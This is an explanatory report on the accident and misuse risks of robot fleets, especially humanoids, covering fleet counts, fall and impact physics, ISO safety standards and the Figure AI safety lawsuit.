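# Robots in daily life and robots with weapons: how to judge the risk of accidents and misuse

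## Which robots are in use, and what makes a fleet dangerous

A robot is a machine that senses part of its surroundings, computes a response and moves. For decades the word mostly meant an arm in a car factory, but it now also covers driverless taxis, vacuum cleaners, drones and machines that walk on two legs. Many of the newer kinds differ from the factory arm in two ways that matter for safety. Engineers train their software on data instead of writing out each movement, and the machines stay connected to the company that makes or runs them. A fleet is all the robots that run the same software under the control of the same operator or maker. How dangerous a fleet is depends on the individual machine, how many there are, who stands near them and who can send them commands.

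### From factory arms to humanoids

A factory arm is a chain of motorised joints with a gripper, welding torch or other tool at the end. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade association, follows the International Organization for Standardization in defining an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three axes of movement. Of the arms that factories added in 2025, 59% handle parts or feed other machines and 16% weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. A large arm can kill a person, so factories traditionally bolt it to the floor and fence it off.

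Warehouse vehicles are low wheeled platforms that carry shelves and pallets. Delivery robots carry parcels and meals on pavements or roads, among people who never agreed to work beside a robot. A robotaxi is a car that takes passengers with nobody at the wheel. *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (Global Times, 2026) reports that companies in Beijing's test zone for driverless vehicles are also trying out street sweepers, patrol vehicles, minibuses and mobile shops. Drones are aircraft with no pilot on board, and the common small ones have four rotors and carry a camera or a light parcel. Four-legged robots, often about the size of a large dog, climb stairs and cross rough ground, mostly to inspect industrial sites.

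A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human body plan, on legs or on a wheeled base. Humanoids are marketed as able to work with the doors, shelves and tools that people built for themselves. A humanoid on two legs is dynamically stable, meaning that it stays upright only while it has power and keeps balancing. An emergency stop that cuts the power therefore makes a walking humanoid fall over, whereas a factory arm stops and is held still by its brakes.

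### Programs, remote operators and trained models

The oldest way to control a robot is a fixed program. An engineer specifies a path that the arm repeats thousands of times a day, so anyone checking its safety can examine the path in advance. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance while watching through its cameras, so safety depends on the operator's skill and the network link. A robot foundation model is a large AI model, trained on images, language and robot movements, that turns a camera view and an instruction such as "put the cups away" into motor commands. It can attempt a task in a kitchen that no engineer has seen, so nobody can list in advance everything it will do there.

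Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a neural network trained on huge numbers of images and texts that can answer questions about a picture. Its training included no motor commands, so the developers collect demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by teleoperation while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commanded movements many times a second, along with the instruction in words. The developers then train the network on these recordings until, given the images, joint positions and instruction, it outputs movements close to what the operator did next. Some designs output movements as a string of symbols, much as a language model outputs words, while others attach a second network that generates smooth motion directly. Engineers call the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers usually train it further on demonstrations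 from the particular robot and job, and sometimes through practice in simulation. When the robot is working, the model repeatedly takes in a new image and outputs a short burst of movement, while a faster conventional controller drives the motors and keeps the robot balanced.

The newest designs add a world model, which predicts how the scene will change as the robot acts. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) expects this to help robots cope better with changing surroundings, though this is a forecast, not a test result. Robotaxi companies train their software in related ways. Tesla uses video of human driving, and Baidu has built a simulator that can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, as The Straits Times reported in *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*.

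Recorded demonstrations for training robots are scarce. The web has plenty of text and pictures but no comparable store of robot movements. In *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026), Eric Guo, who runs the Shenzhen company AI² Robotics, says that gathering varied enough data at scale could take years. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) describes most current humanoid applications as specialised and often dependent on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. A video of a humanoid folding shirts may therefore show a trained model, a fixed routine or a robot controlled by someone in another room, and the viewer usually can't tell which.

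### How many there are

Industrial robots have the longest statistical record. Factories had 5 million in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Its figures for service robots are rougher. They total what 238 suppliers reported, without scaling up to the whole industry, so they are best read as minimums. By that count, companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,500 for moving goods in warehouses, factories and deliveries. Consumers bought 34.2 million robots, mainly domestic ones.

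Goldman Sachs put the worldwide commercial robotaxi fleet at roughly 7,000 in 2025 and projects about 1 million by 2030, according to Global Times. The 2025 figure is already out of date. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which relies on a Semafor report with unnamed sources. *小马智行* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, lists 2,768 robotaxis for Pony.ai at the end of September and more than 1,800 for WeRide at the end of July. Together, the three companies have about 8,500 vehicles, not counting Baidu's service in 30 cities or Tesla's cars. Tesla had 1,302 robotaxis registered in Texas on 11 November, according to *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) from the enthusiast site Tesla Mag, which notes that a registered car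 is not necessarily in service.

There are fewer humanoid robots than the publicity suggests, and estimates of their number vary. For 2025, the International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000, while the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped, according to TechNode. Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installed in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, and the International Data Corporation (IDC) counted around 18,000, according to CGTN (2026). For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global estimates about 19,100, with more than 97% from Chinese makers, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint's figure for the same six months is over 22,000.

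| Who counts | Shipped or installed in 2025 | First half of 2026 | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia, in TechNode | about 13,000 | – | – | – |
| Smart Analytics Global, in TechRepublic | – | about 19,100 | about 60,000 | 500,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | over 22,000 | over 50,000 | – |
| IDC | about 18,000 | – | – | over 510,000 |
| International Federation of Robotics | about 7,000 (full size only) | – | – | – |

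Much of the gap comes from firms defining "humanoid" differently. The federation's count of 7,000 includes only robots taller than 140 cm and excludes consumer and military models, according to *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (The Straits Times, 2026). Size makes a large difference because many humanoids are small. IDC credits AgiBot, the biggest maker, with about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, of which only 1,300 were full-size. Treating every humanoid in the headline count as adult-sized would therefore overstate how many heavy robots are in use. Firms also differ on which transfers they count. A Morgan Stanley forecast for China, reported by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), includes only external sales and omits prototypes, trial units and robots that makers keep for their own use.

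Shipments so far provide a check on the forecasts for 2026. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter, which brought the year's total above 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Another quarter at that pace would bring the total to around 54,000, so a figure between 50,000 and 60,000 looks reasonable. Bank of America's estimate of 90,000, cited by The Straits Times, would require more shipments in the last three months than in the previous nine. The forecasts for 2030 are less reliable. IDC (2026) and Smart Analytics Global both forecast about half a million a year, but Bank of America expects 1.2 million, and all of them assume demand that buyers have not yet shown. Chan quotes investors and analysts who find the uses still very limited, and notes that the Chinese government itself has warned of a bubble.

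Sources disagree most about what the robots are used for. Smart Analytics Global puts more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026 in industrial and commercial use. For the same period, Counterpoint puts more than 60% in entertainment, performance, data production and research, with about 19% in service and guiding, 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehouses and logistics. Both can be right only if "commercial" is defined broadly enough to include customers such as companies that rent out robots to perform at events, a market Counterpoint describes as busy. IDC's figures are closer to Counterpoint's, with more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, and that carmakers ran pilots with fewer than 100 per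 plant. On balance, the evidence favours Counterpoint's account, in which most of the robots are used outside industry, at least up to the autumn of 2026.

How a robot is used matters for safety because it affects who comes within the robot's reach. Robots that produce training data work among paid staff in a hall, while robot guides in theme parks work among children. According to IT之家, AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong parks in southern China by the end of 2026. Counterpoint attributes most of the third quarter's growth to visitor attractions, shops and other places open to the public.

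### Hazard, severity, exposure and risk

Safety engineers use four terms to assess the danger of a machine: hazard, severity, exposure and risk. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a 60 kg robot that falls when its power fails. Severity is how bad the harm would be, from a bruise to a broken hip to death. Exposure is how often and for how long people are where the hazard can reach them. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability, which depends largely on exposure. A humanoid robot at the top of a staircase is a hazard even when the stairs are empty, but the risk is almost zero until someone, such as a toddler, is on them.

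Exposure needs a unit. For cars it is distance: Waymo's had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace a kind of crash that happens once in 100 million miles will turn up about twice a year, however rare it looks to any one passenger. For robots in homes and shops the convenient unit is the robot-year, one robot in use for one year. The harm to expect from a fleet in a year is then

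expected harm = number of robots × harmful events per robot-year × average severity of an event.

### Why strength, number and command multiply

The formula covers accidents that happen one at a time. It leaves out cases where many robots do the same harmful thing at once, because of a fault in shared software or an order from someone who controls them all. The claim to be tested is therefore that a fleet is more dangerous when each machine can physically do more, when there are more machines, and when fewer people control them.

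A rough way to write the worst single event is

worst event = worst harm from one robot × number of robots × share of them that one command can reach.

Because the terms multiply, the product stays small if any one of them is very small. Robot vacuum cleaners are an example. Consumers own tens of millions of domestic robots, and a maker can often send new software to every connected unit it has sold. But a vacuum cleaner weighs a few kilograms, has no hands and can't climb a stair. Someone who took control of a million of them could spy through their cameras or trip some people, but could do little else with their motors.

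A single factory arm, by contrast, is strong enough to cause harm, but it is fixed in place, a fence keeps exposure low, and a fault in its program can harm only the people inside one cell. The world's 5 million arms don't add up to one large danger so long as thousands of separate factories run them on separate programs.

A connected humanoid fleet combines hazards that the other two types have separately. Each robot is weaker than a large factory arm but heavy enough to hurt someone, moves among people, and has hands that can open a door or pick up a knife. A built-in weapon would greatly increase the harm each robot could do. A remote update, which is new software that the maker sends over a network, can reach every robot in a night.

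The share of robots under one command needs more care than the other terms because it may not change the average number of injuries per year. Suppose 10,000 robots each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of injuring someone. If the failures are independent, the fleet injures about 10 people a year, and between 4 and 16 in nearly every year. Now suppose the robots share a single fault that has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of making every robot injure someone at once. The long-run average is still 10 a year, but nobody is hurt in 999 years out of 1,000, and 10,000 people are hurt in the remaining year. A few years without injuries would therefore not show that a fleet is free of such a fault.

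Central command also makes a fleet safer. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from the state's motorways after several incidents, including one in which three driverless cars entered a construction zone. Waymo then restricted motorway rides in every market where it offered them, from the San Francisco Bay Area to Miami, as Сега reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). No authority could correct thousands of human drivers that quickly. Central control lets ordinary faults be corrected sooner but makes the worst fault larger, so it matters who can issue a fleet-wide command and what stops a bad one. The production of humanoid robots is already fairly concentrated. Smart Analytics Global estimates that AgiBot and Unitree together shipped three-quarters of all units in the first half of 2026. Market shares do not show how much control either company keeps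 over a robot after selling it.

### An example fleet of 10,000 humanoids

In a hypothetical example, one company owns 10,000 identical humanoid robots and rents them to homes and shops. Each is 1.7 m tall, weighs 60 kg and walks on two legs. They all run the same robot foundation model. The company can update them remotely, and its staff can teleoperate a robot when the model gets stuck.

Parts of such a fleet already exist. Matrix Robotics in Shanghai sells a 1.7 m humanoid for around $99,000, and the Shenzhen firm EngineAI offers a full-sized one from $26,600, according to Chan. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts AgiBot's output at 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, though these were of several models and sizes. Counterpoint expects makers to set up dedicated platforms to manage and maintain the robots they lease. Waymo's fleet,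 which has one operator and a common driving system, is probably the closest working example.

The use of these robots in homes is the speculative part of the example. Smart Analytics Global does not expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a mass market within five years, and 10,000 full-size machines would be more than the federation counted in worldwide sales in all of 2025. Use in shops is closer. IT之家 reports that the Chinese maker Galbot has moved its pharmacy robots from trials into daily operation. If each robot in the example spends four hours a day within reach of a person, the fleet accumulates 10,000 robot-years and 14.6 million hours of close contact every year.

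## Measuring how badly one robot can hurt a person

The worst harm one robot can do to a person depends on its height, mass, joint strength and speed, which makers often publish. In a fleet, this harm multiplies all the other risk factors. Engineers can use school physics to calculate the energy of a fall from the robot's height and mass. For blows and squeezes, they can use limits written for factory arms that work beside people. Those limits don't cover a robot that holds a kitchen knife or carries hot oil, and even a weak robot could kill with either.

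### The energy of a fall

The simplest model treats the robot as a rigid rod with its mass spread evenly from end to end. The rod tips over with its feet on the spot and nothing slows it. Its centre of mass starts at half its height and finishes on the floor, so gravity supplies

fall energy = mass × g × height ÷ 2

where g, the acceleration due to gravity, is 9.81 m/s². For the example robot, which is 1.7 m tall and weighs 60 kg, this comes to 60 × 9.81 × 0.85, or about 500 joules. A 10 kg dumbbell dropped from a window 5 m up lands with about the same energy.

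The speed of the head follows from the energy. A rod turning about one end has a moment of inertia (the rotational counterpart of mass) of mass × height² ÷ 3. Half of that, times the square of the turning rate, must equal the fall energy, so the square of the turning rate is 3 × g ÷ height. The head is a full height away from the pivot, which gives

head speed at the floor = √(3 × g × height)

The example robot's head lands at 7.1 m/s, or about 25 km/h. The formula doesn't include mass, so a light robot's head lands as fast as a heavy robot's if they are equally tall. The head also lands faster than an object dropped from 1.7 m, which would reach 5.8 m/s, because the lower part of the rod falls more slowly than it would in free fall and the energy difference goes into the upper part. The tip of the rod hits like a 20 kg weight, which is a third of the robot's mass.

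A falling robot usually hits a person before it reaches the ground. The energy released by then is the full amount times (1 − cosine of the lean angle). Suppose a toddler 85 cm tall stands 1.5 m in front of the robot. The robot's head hits the child at a lean of 60 degrees, when half the energy has been released and the head is moving at 5 m/s. An adult standing 1.1 m away is hit in the chest at about 3.4 m/s. Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, the whole fall takes roughly 1.2 seconds, and the robot takes about a second to reach 45 degrees. An alert adult might step aside in that time, but a toddler probably wouldn't.

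A real fall can deliver less or more energy than the model predicts. Buckling knees shorten the rod and absorb some energy, while a heavy torso raises the centre of mass and walking adds forward speed. Five hundred joules is a reasonable middle estimate, but an unlucky fall could exceed it.

### Why size matters so much

A robot of the same shape and materials but half the height is also half as wide and half as deep, so it has one eighth of the mass. Its centre of mass drops half as far, so the fall releases one sixteenth of the energy, 31 joules instead of 500. The half-size robot would weigh 7.5 kg and its head would still land at 5 m/s, so most of the gain comes from the lower mass.

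The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, uses the same kind of scaling to warn against trusting demonstrations by small robots. He has felt quite safe walking within centimetres of half-size humanoids. But doubling every length multiplies the mass by eight, and he concludes that a full-size robot's motors must put in eight times the energy to keep it balanced. That is probably an underestimate. The same acceleration takes eight times the force, but energy is force times distance, and the distances double too, so the energy is sixteen times larger. Brooks also expects more than eight, but his reason is that a leg's strength grows only with its cross-section, so a bigger robot needs disproportionately thick legs.

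His main worry is the energy that the motors add, which the rod model leaves out. People walk on springy legs whose tendons store energy from one step and return it in the next. Current humanoids have stiff bodies and stay upright by using powerful motors to add energy whenever they start to tip. If the correction works, the legs push that energy back into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds, but if it fails, the legs can be off the ground and accelerating fast when they hit someone nearby. Someone standing outside the path of the fall may therefore still be within reach of a flailing leg.

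Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size robot while it walks. He doesn't explain how he arrived at the distance, but the geometry supports roughly that figure. A 1.7 m robot that topples with its arms stretched out covers a little over 2 m of floor, and a stumbling step or two before the fall can add most of another metre. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids. He also has experience of the danger. He was much too close when Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, fell over some years ago, and he hasn't gone near a walking one since.

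### How hard a robot may hit

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robot arms that share a workspace with people. It lists the maximum force and pressure a robot may apply to each part of the body. ISO has since moved these limits into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The pressure limits come largely from experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults until they reported that it began to hurt.

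The table distinguishes between a person who can recoil from the contact and one the robot has pinned against something. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons when the person is pinned and 280 newtons for a brief knock. (A newton is roughly the weight of a 100 g apple.) For the skull, it is 130 newtons, with no higher limit for a knock, because designers are supposed to keep the robot away from the head altogether.

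A force limit is awkward for a programmer, who controls speed. To convert one into the other, ISO/TS 15066 models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring is the soft tissue of the body part, with stiffness k. The energy of the two masses closing on each other at speed v is ½ × μ × v², where μ is the reduced mass, given by

1 ÷ μ = 1 ÷ (mass of robot part) + 1 ÷ (mass of body part)

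At the moment of greatest compression all of this energy is in the spring, which then holds F² ÷ (2 × k). Setting the two expressions equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within the limit F:

v = F ÷ √(μ × k)

The specification gives the chest a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre. For the robot, it counts half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus whatever the arm carries, so a 6 kg arm holding a 1 kg bottle has an effective mass of 4 kg. The reduced mass is then 3.6 kg and the speed limit is 280 ÷ √(3.6 × 25,000), or 0.93 m/s. If the robot walks stiffly into someone, its effective mass is its full 60 kg, so the reduced mass rises to 24 kg and the limit falls to 0.36 m/s.

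| What strikes the chest | Effective mass | Reduced mass | Highest speed within 280 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with a light load | 4 kg | 3.6 kg | 0.93 m/s |
| The same arm with 4 kg more in its hand | 8 kg | 6.7 kg | 0.69 m/s |
| Head end of the toppling robot | 20 kg | 13.3 kg | 0.49 m/s |
| Whole robot walking | 60 kg | 24 kg | 0.36 m/s |

An arm can still do useful work at 0.9 m/s, but a walking limit of 0.36 m/s is much less practical because people walk at about 1.4 m/s. At that pace, the example robot would hit a chest with nearly 1,100 newtons, about four times the limit. If the robot fell and struck the adult from the earlier example at 3.4 m/s, the force would be about 2,000 newtons, seven times the limit, and the model predicts that the chest would compress by 8 cm. A rib cage does not behave like a simple spring over that distance, so the exact force is unreliable, but a fall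 would clearly far exceed the limits.

In homes, the limits are too strict for some contacts and too loose for others. They are based on pain, so a blow slightly above a limit will normally leave a bruise at most. But they are also based on healthy adults who can keep their balance. A nudge well within the chest limit can knock a frail person down the stairs, and a robot hand at the height of an adult's hip is level with a small child's face.

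### Squeezing, gripping and carrying

When a robot traps a person against a wall, its speed and mass matter less than the strength of its motors, because the person can't recoil and the motors can keep pushing. The force at the end of a limb is the torque of the joint divided by the distance from it, so a shoulder that produces 100 newton-metres can press with 200 newtons at a point half a metre away. That exceeds the 140 newtons allowed on a trapped chest. Software can limit the torque, but only if the robot's sensors and controller detect that something soft is in the way.

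Cutting a robot's power doesn't necessarily free a person it is squeezing. If a 60 kg robot collapses and rests half its weight on someone's chest, it presses with about 290 newtons, twice the limit, until someone moves it. Brakes that lock an arm in place after a stop will also keep it clamped around a wrist. A rescuer needs a way to release the joints by hand and enough strength to roll the robot aside.

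A useful grip can also exceed the force limits. If a robot holds a smooth object between two fingertips and the friction coefficient is 0.5, each fingertip must press with a force equal to the object's weight. Holding a 25 kg case this way takes 245 newtons, while the limit for a trapped hand or finger is 140 newtons. A robot that can carry the case this way can therefore crush a finger it doesn't recognise. Handles, or a second arm under the load, reduce the grip force it needs.

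The harm a robot can do also depends on what it is holding. Suppose a robot pushes the tip of a kitchen knife forward with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. If the tip has an area of 0.1 mm², the pressure is 10,000 newtons per square centimetre, more than 80 times what the table allows for a trapped breastbone. The arm's force stays far below the chest limit, so a safety system that monitors only the force in the joints would not detect the danger. A robot that spills a pan of oil at 180 °C can disfigure a child without touching anyone. A robot also needs almost no strength to cause harm by lighting a stove, mixing cleaning products or handing out the wrong medicine.

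Batteries are also a hazard, even when the robot isn't moving. A humanoid that works for a few hours between charges stores about 2 kilowatt-hours, or 7.2 million joules, which is about 14,000 times the energy of its fall. A damaged or badly made lithium-ion cell can overheat until it ignites the cells next to it, giving off toxic and flammable gas, and this may happen while the robot is charging and the household is asleep. Falls make overheating more likely because each one jolts the battery pack.

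A single unarmed humanoid can therefore kill someone, either by falling on a small child or with something it is carrying, though most contacts would cause a bruise or no injury. Estimating how often the serious cases happen requires accident records.

### Why an emergency stop can make things worse

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. In a category 1 stop, the machine comes to rest under its own control and then loses power. In a category 2 stop, it comes to rest and the power stays on. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power can start moving again.

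A category 0 stop makes a walking humanoid fall like the falling rod. A category 2 stop would let it stand still and balance, but would leave the motors under the control of the same software that may have caused the emergency. Engineers who want a proper emergency stop therefore look to category 1, in which the robot kneels, sits or lowers itself to the floor and the power goes off once it can rest there without balancing.

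Kneeling would lower the example robot's centre of mass by perhaps 35 cm. The motors, acting as brakes, would absorb about 200 of the 500 joules, and a robot that tipped over from its knees would still have about 300 joules left. The main benefit is that a kneeling robot with a wide enough base doesn't tip. However, kneeling takes about a second and needs clear floor, working legs, a charged battery and a controller that can detect the robot's orientation. An emergency may begin when any of these fails. On a staircase, or with a child clinging to its leg, the robot may have nowhere safe to kneel.

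A simpler fallback is to connect the motor windings to each other when power fails. The motors then resist being turned, so the robot sinks more slowly than it would with free joints. This works without a battery, but it can't steer the fall away from someone.

One reader of Brooks's essay suggested cutting the motors as soon as the robot senses that it is falling and its limbs are moving too fast. Brooks replied that the limbs already have their energy by then and will hit just as hard. He thinks the robot has to stop before it falls, and that a robot on wheels is inherently safer because losing power doesn't by itself make it fall. That is true of a robot with a broad base and a low centre of mass, but a humanoid balancing on two wheels can fall when it loses power, just like one on legs.

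The remaining option is to keep people out of range. Cameras, laser scanners or radar detect someone approaching, and the robot stops before they get close. Safety engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. If the robot needs 0.2 seconds to notice the person and 1.3 seconds to kneel, the person covers 2.4 m in that time. Adding the 1.7 m reach of a fall gives 4.1 m of clear floor in every direction, or 5.4 m if we use Brooks's 3 m instead of 1.7 m. A warehouse has room for this, but the method won't work in a kitchen, which is too small, or for a robot that has to touch people, such as one that helps someone out of bed.

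Companies that already use full-size humanoids at work mostly keep them physically separate from people. A commenter on Brooks's page, identifying as one of Digit's developers, said that the robot works in a cell away from staff, which regulators accept for any robot. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for a version that could leave the cell in industrial settings. Brooks advised readers not to expect it that soon. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety. Recent work favoured sensors that predict collisions, joints that yield under force, and controllers that cope with hardware failures and falls. The review also found that research was slow to adopt the relevant safety standards.

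### Which safety standards apply

The standards don't cover the places where the company wants to rent out the example fleet. ISO (2025) limits the first part of ISO 10218, which covers the robot itself, to industrial environments. It excludes products such as service robots and consumer products, and places where the public, children or adults who aren't at work have access. The chest calculation above therefore applies a factory limit to a robot in a shop. This is the best available limit, but a maker can't claim that a shop robot is safe because it complies with ISO 10218.

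No existing standard fully covers balancing robots, even inside factories, according to the proposal for a new standard that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that actively balance. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers robots that assist people, does not cover industrial settings.

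The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on two legs, four legs or wheels. It was still a working draft in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body. ISO now lists the standard as a committee draft under review. A draft international standard and a vote by the national standards bodies normally follow, so a maker cannot yet certify a robot against a finished text.

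ISO limits the draft to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so publication won't settle the matter for homes and shops. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. That rules out a humanoid that a person steers remotely the whole time, although it would fall just as heavily. The draft doesn't cover dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids either. A second part, on how to install such robots for a particular job, is to follow.

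For robots outside industry, the draft refers readers to ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots. It covers mobile servants, machines that carry a person and devices that a person wears for support. A household humanoid is closest to a mobile servant. However, the standard predates current humanoids and the robot foundation models that run them, and ISO's committee has been preparing a revision that extends it to service robots in general. Until ISO finishes both the draft and the revision, a company that puts a full-size walking humanoid in a shop has to argue much of its safety case from first principles.

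### Lighter and softer bodies

Designers can remove some of the danger before any software runs. We can calculate how much with the rod formula, using the heights and masses that makers publish. Noetix, a Beijing company, sells a child-sized humanoid called Bumi. Unitree's G1 is about as tall as an eight-year-old, and its H1 is full-size. The Norwegian-American company 1X designed NEO for homes, with a soft covering and motors that pull on tendons. Boston Dynamics built the electric Atlas for heavy factory work.

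| Robot | Height | Mass | Fall energy | Head speed at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | 0.94 m | 12 kg | 55 J | 5.3 m/s |
| Unitree G1 | 1.32 m | 35 kg | 227 J | 6.2 m/s |
| 1X NEO | 1.68 m | 30 kg | 247 J | 7.0 m/s |
| Unitree H1 | 1.8 m | 47 kg | 415 J | 7.3 m/s |
| Example robot | 1.7 m | 60 kg | 500 J | 7.1 m/s |
| Boston Dynamics Atlas | 1.9 m | 90 kg | 839 J | 7.5 m/s |

The factor of sixteen applies only to exact scale models, and the G1 isn't one. If the example robot shrank to 1.32 m, it would weigh about 28 kg, but the G1 weighs 35 kg because motors and batteries don't shrink in proportion. The G1 falls with almost as much energy as NEO, which is much taller, so a buyer who judges by height alone could easily think the G1 is the safer of the two.

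When a robot arm hits someone, the gearing in its joints can matter more than the arm's weight. Gearing multiplies the motor's inertia at the joint by the square of the gear ratio, so a motor that turns 100 times for each turn of the joint has 10,000 times the effect. A small rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² then acts like 1 kg·m² at the joint. Half a metre along the arm, that is equivalent to an extra 4 kg, as much as the whole effective mass in the chest example. With a ratio of 10 to 1, the same rotor would add only 40 grams. This is why some designers choose larger motors with little gearing, which let a person push the arm back by hand. Tendons also help, because they allow the heavy motors to sit in the torso and keep the forearm light.

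Padding lowers the stiffness k. ISO/TS 15066 gives the skull a stiffness of 150 newtons per millimetre and the head a mass of 4.4 kg, so a bare 4 kg arm that hits it at 1 m/s produces a force of about 560 newtons. A foam layer with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre compresses by 14 mm and reduces the force to 140 newtons, slightly above the limit of 130. The same foam is nearly useless for a fall, because it would have to compress by more than 30 cm to absorb 500 joules.

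These robots can still exert large forces. Unitree lists a peak torque of 360 newton-metres for the H1's knee, which produces 900 newtons at the end of a 40 cm shin. The basic G1's knee produces 90 newton-metres, or 300 newtons at 30 cm. According to 1X, NEO can lift 70 kg, more than twice its own weight. That takes nearly 690 newtons, almost five times the limit for a trapped chest. NEO's tendons and soft covering make it much safer in a collision, but someone pinned by it would depend on software to limit the force.

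### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robot makers publish mass and height far more readily than measurements of impact force. One of the few public claims about how hard a full-size humanoid can hit comes from a lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoids for factories and homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, filed the complaint on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

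The blog article *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* gives the fullest account of the complaint. Gruendel alleges that in impact tests the company's Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, and more than enough to fracture an adult skull. Robotics and Automation News (2025) puts the alleged force at more than twice that needed to fracture one. Gruendel also describes a malfunction in which a robot punched a stainless-steel refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. Reports differ on the depth of the resulting gash. Robotics and Automation News, citing other outlets, gives three-quarters of an inch, while *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* and Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, both give a quarter of an inch.

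Gruendel also claims that the robots could not reliably sense people nearby, that staff stood close to them without barriers or dependable emergency-stop controls, and that Figure dropped work on certifying the emergency stop. He alleges that the company removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked and that, after investors had committed their money, it cut back a safety plan it had shown them.

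The contact formula gives a rough check on the force claim. Twenty times the skull limit of 130 newtons is 2,600 newtons. To produce that force, a 4 kg arm would have to hit a head at about 4.6 m/s, which is far faster than housework requires but conceivable for a robot that malfunctions at full speed. If Figure's engineers measured the force against a rigid steel plate, which is much stiffer than a head, a lower speed would produce the same reading. The allegation is therefore physically plausible, but without the speed, the contact surface and the part of the robot that struck it, we can't tell from the number how hard the robot would hit someone while loading a dishwasher.

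Figure denies the claims. According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel counters that he received a pay rise and a favourable review weeks before his dismissal on 2 September 2025. Figure could point to a LinkedIn post from that June in which he praised its "safety-forward approach" and described its battery as probably the safest on any humanoid. But that post was about the battery and does little to settle what the impact tests found.

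Gruendel has asked for a jury trial, according to Thubron. A year later, on 6 December, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) noted that no court had tested any of his claims at trial. Figure has since replaced the Figure 02 with the Figure 03, so even a verdict on the tests would apply to a robot the company no longer builds.

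## Estimating how many accidents a fleet will cause

Predicting how many people a fleet will hurt requires a rate, such as serious injuries per robot-year or crashes per million miles. Factory robots have decades of accident records, and robotaxis have hundreds of millions of measured miles. Humanoids have neither, so any estimate for the example fleet has to rely on data from machines that work in other places and among other people.

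### Turning incidents into a rate

The basic calculation is

rate = events reported ÷ (share of events that people report × exposure)

Suppose staff report 12 injuries in a year from the 10,000 example robots, and a survey of customers suggests that half of injuries get reported. The best estimate is then 24 injuries in 10,000 robot-years, or 2.4 per 1,000.

An "event" needs a fixed minimum severity. Otherwise, a company can halve its rate by leaving out bruises. Since 2015, OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, has required employers under its authority to report within 24 hours any work injury that leads to an amputation, the loss of an eye or admission to hospital. Below, "serious injury" means any of these or a death.

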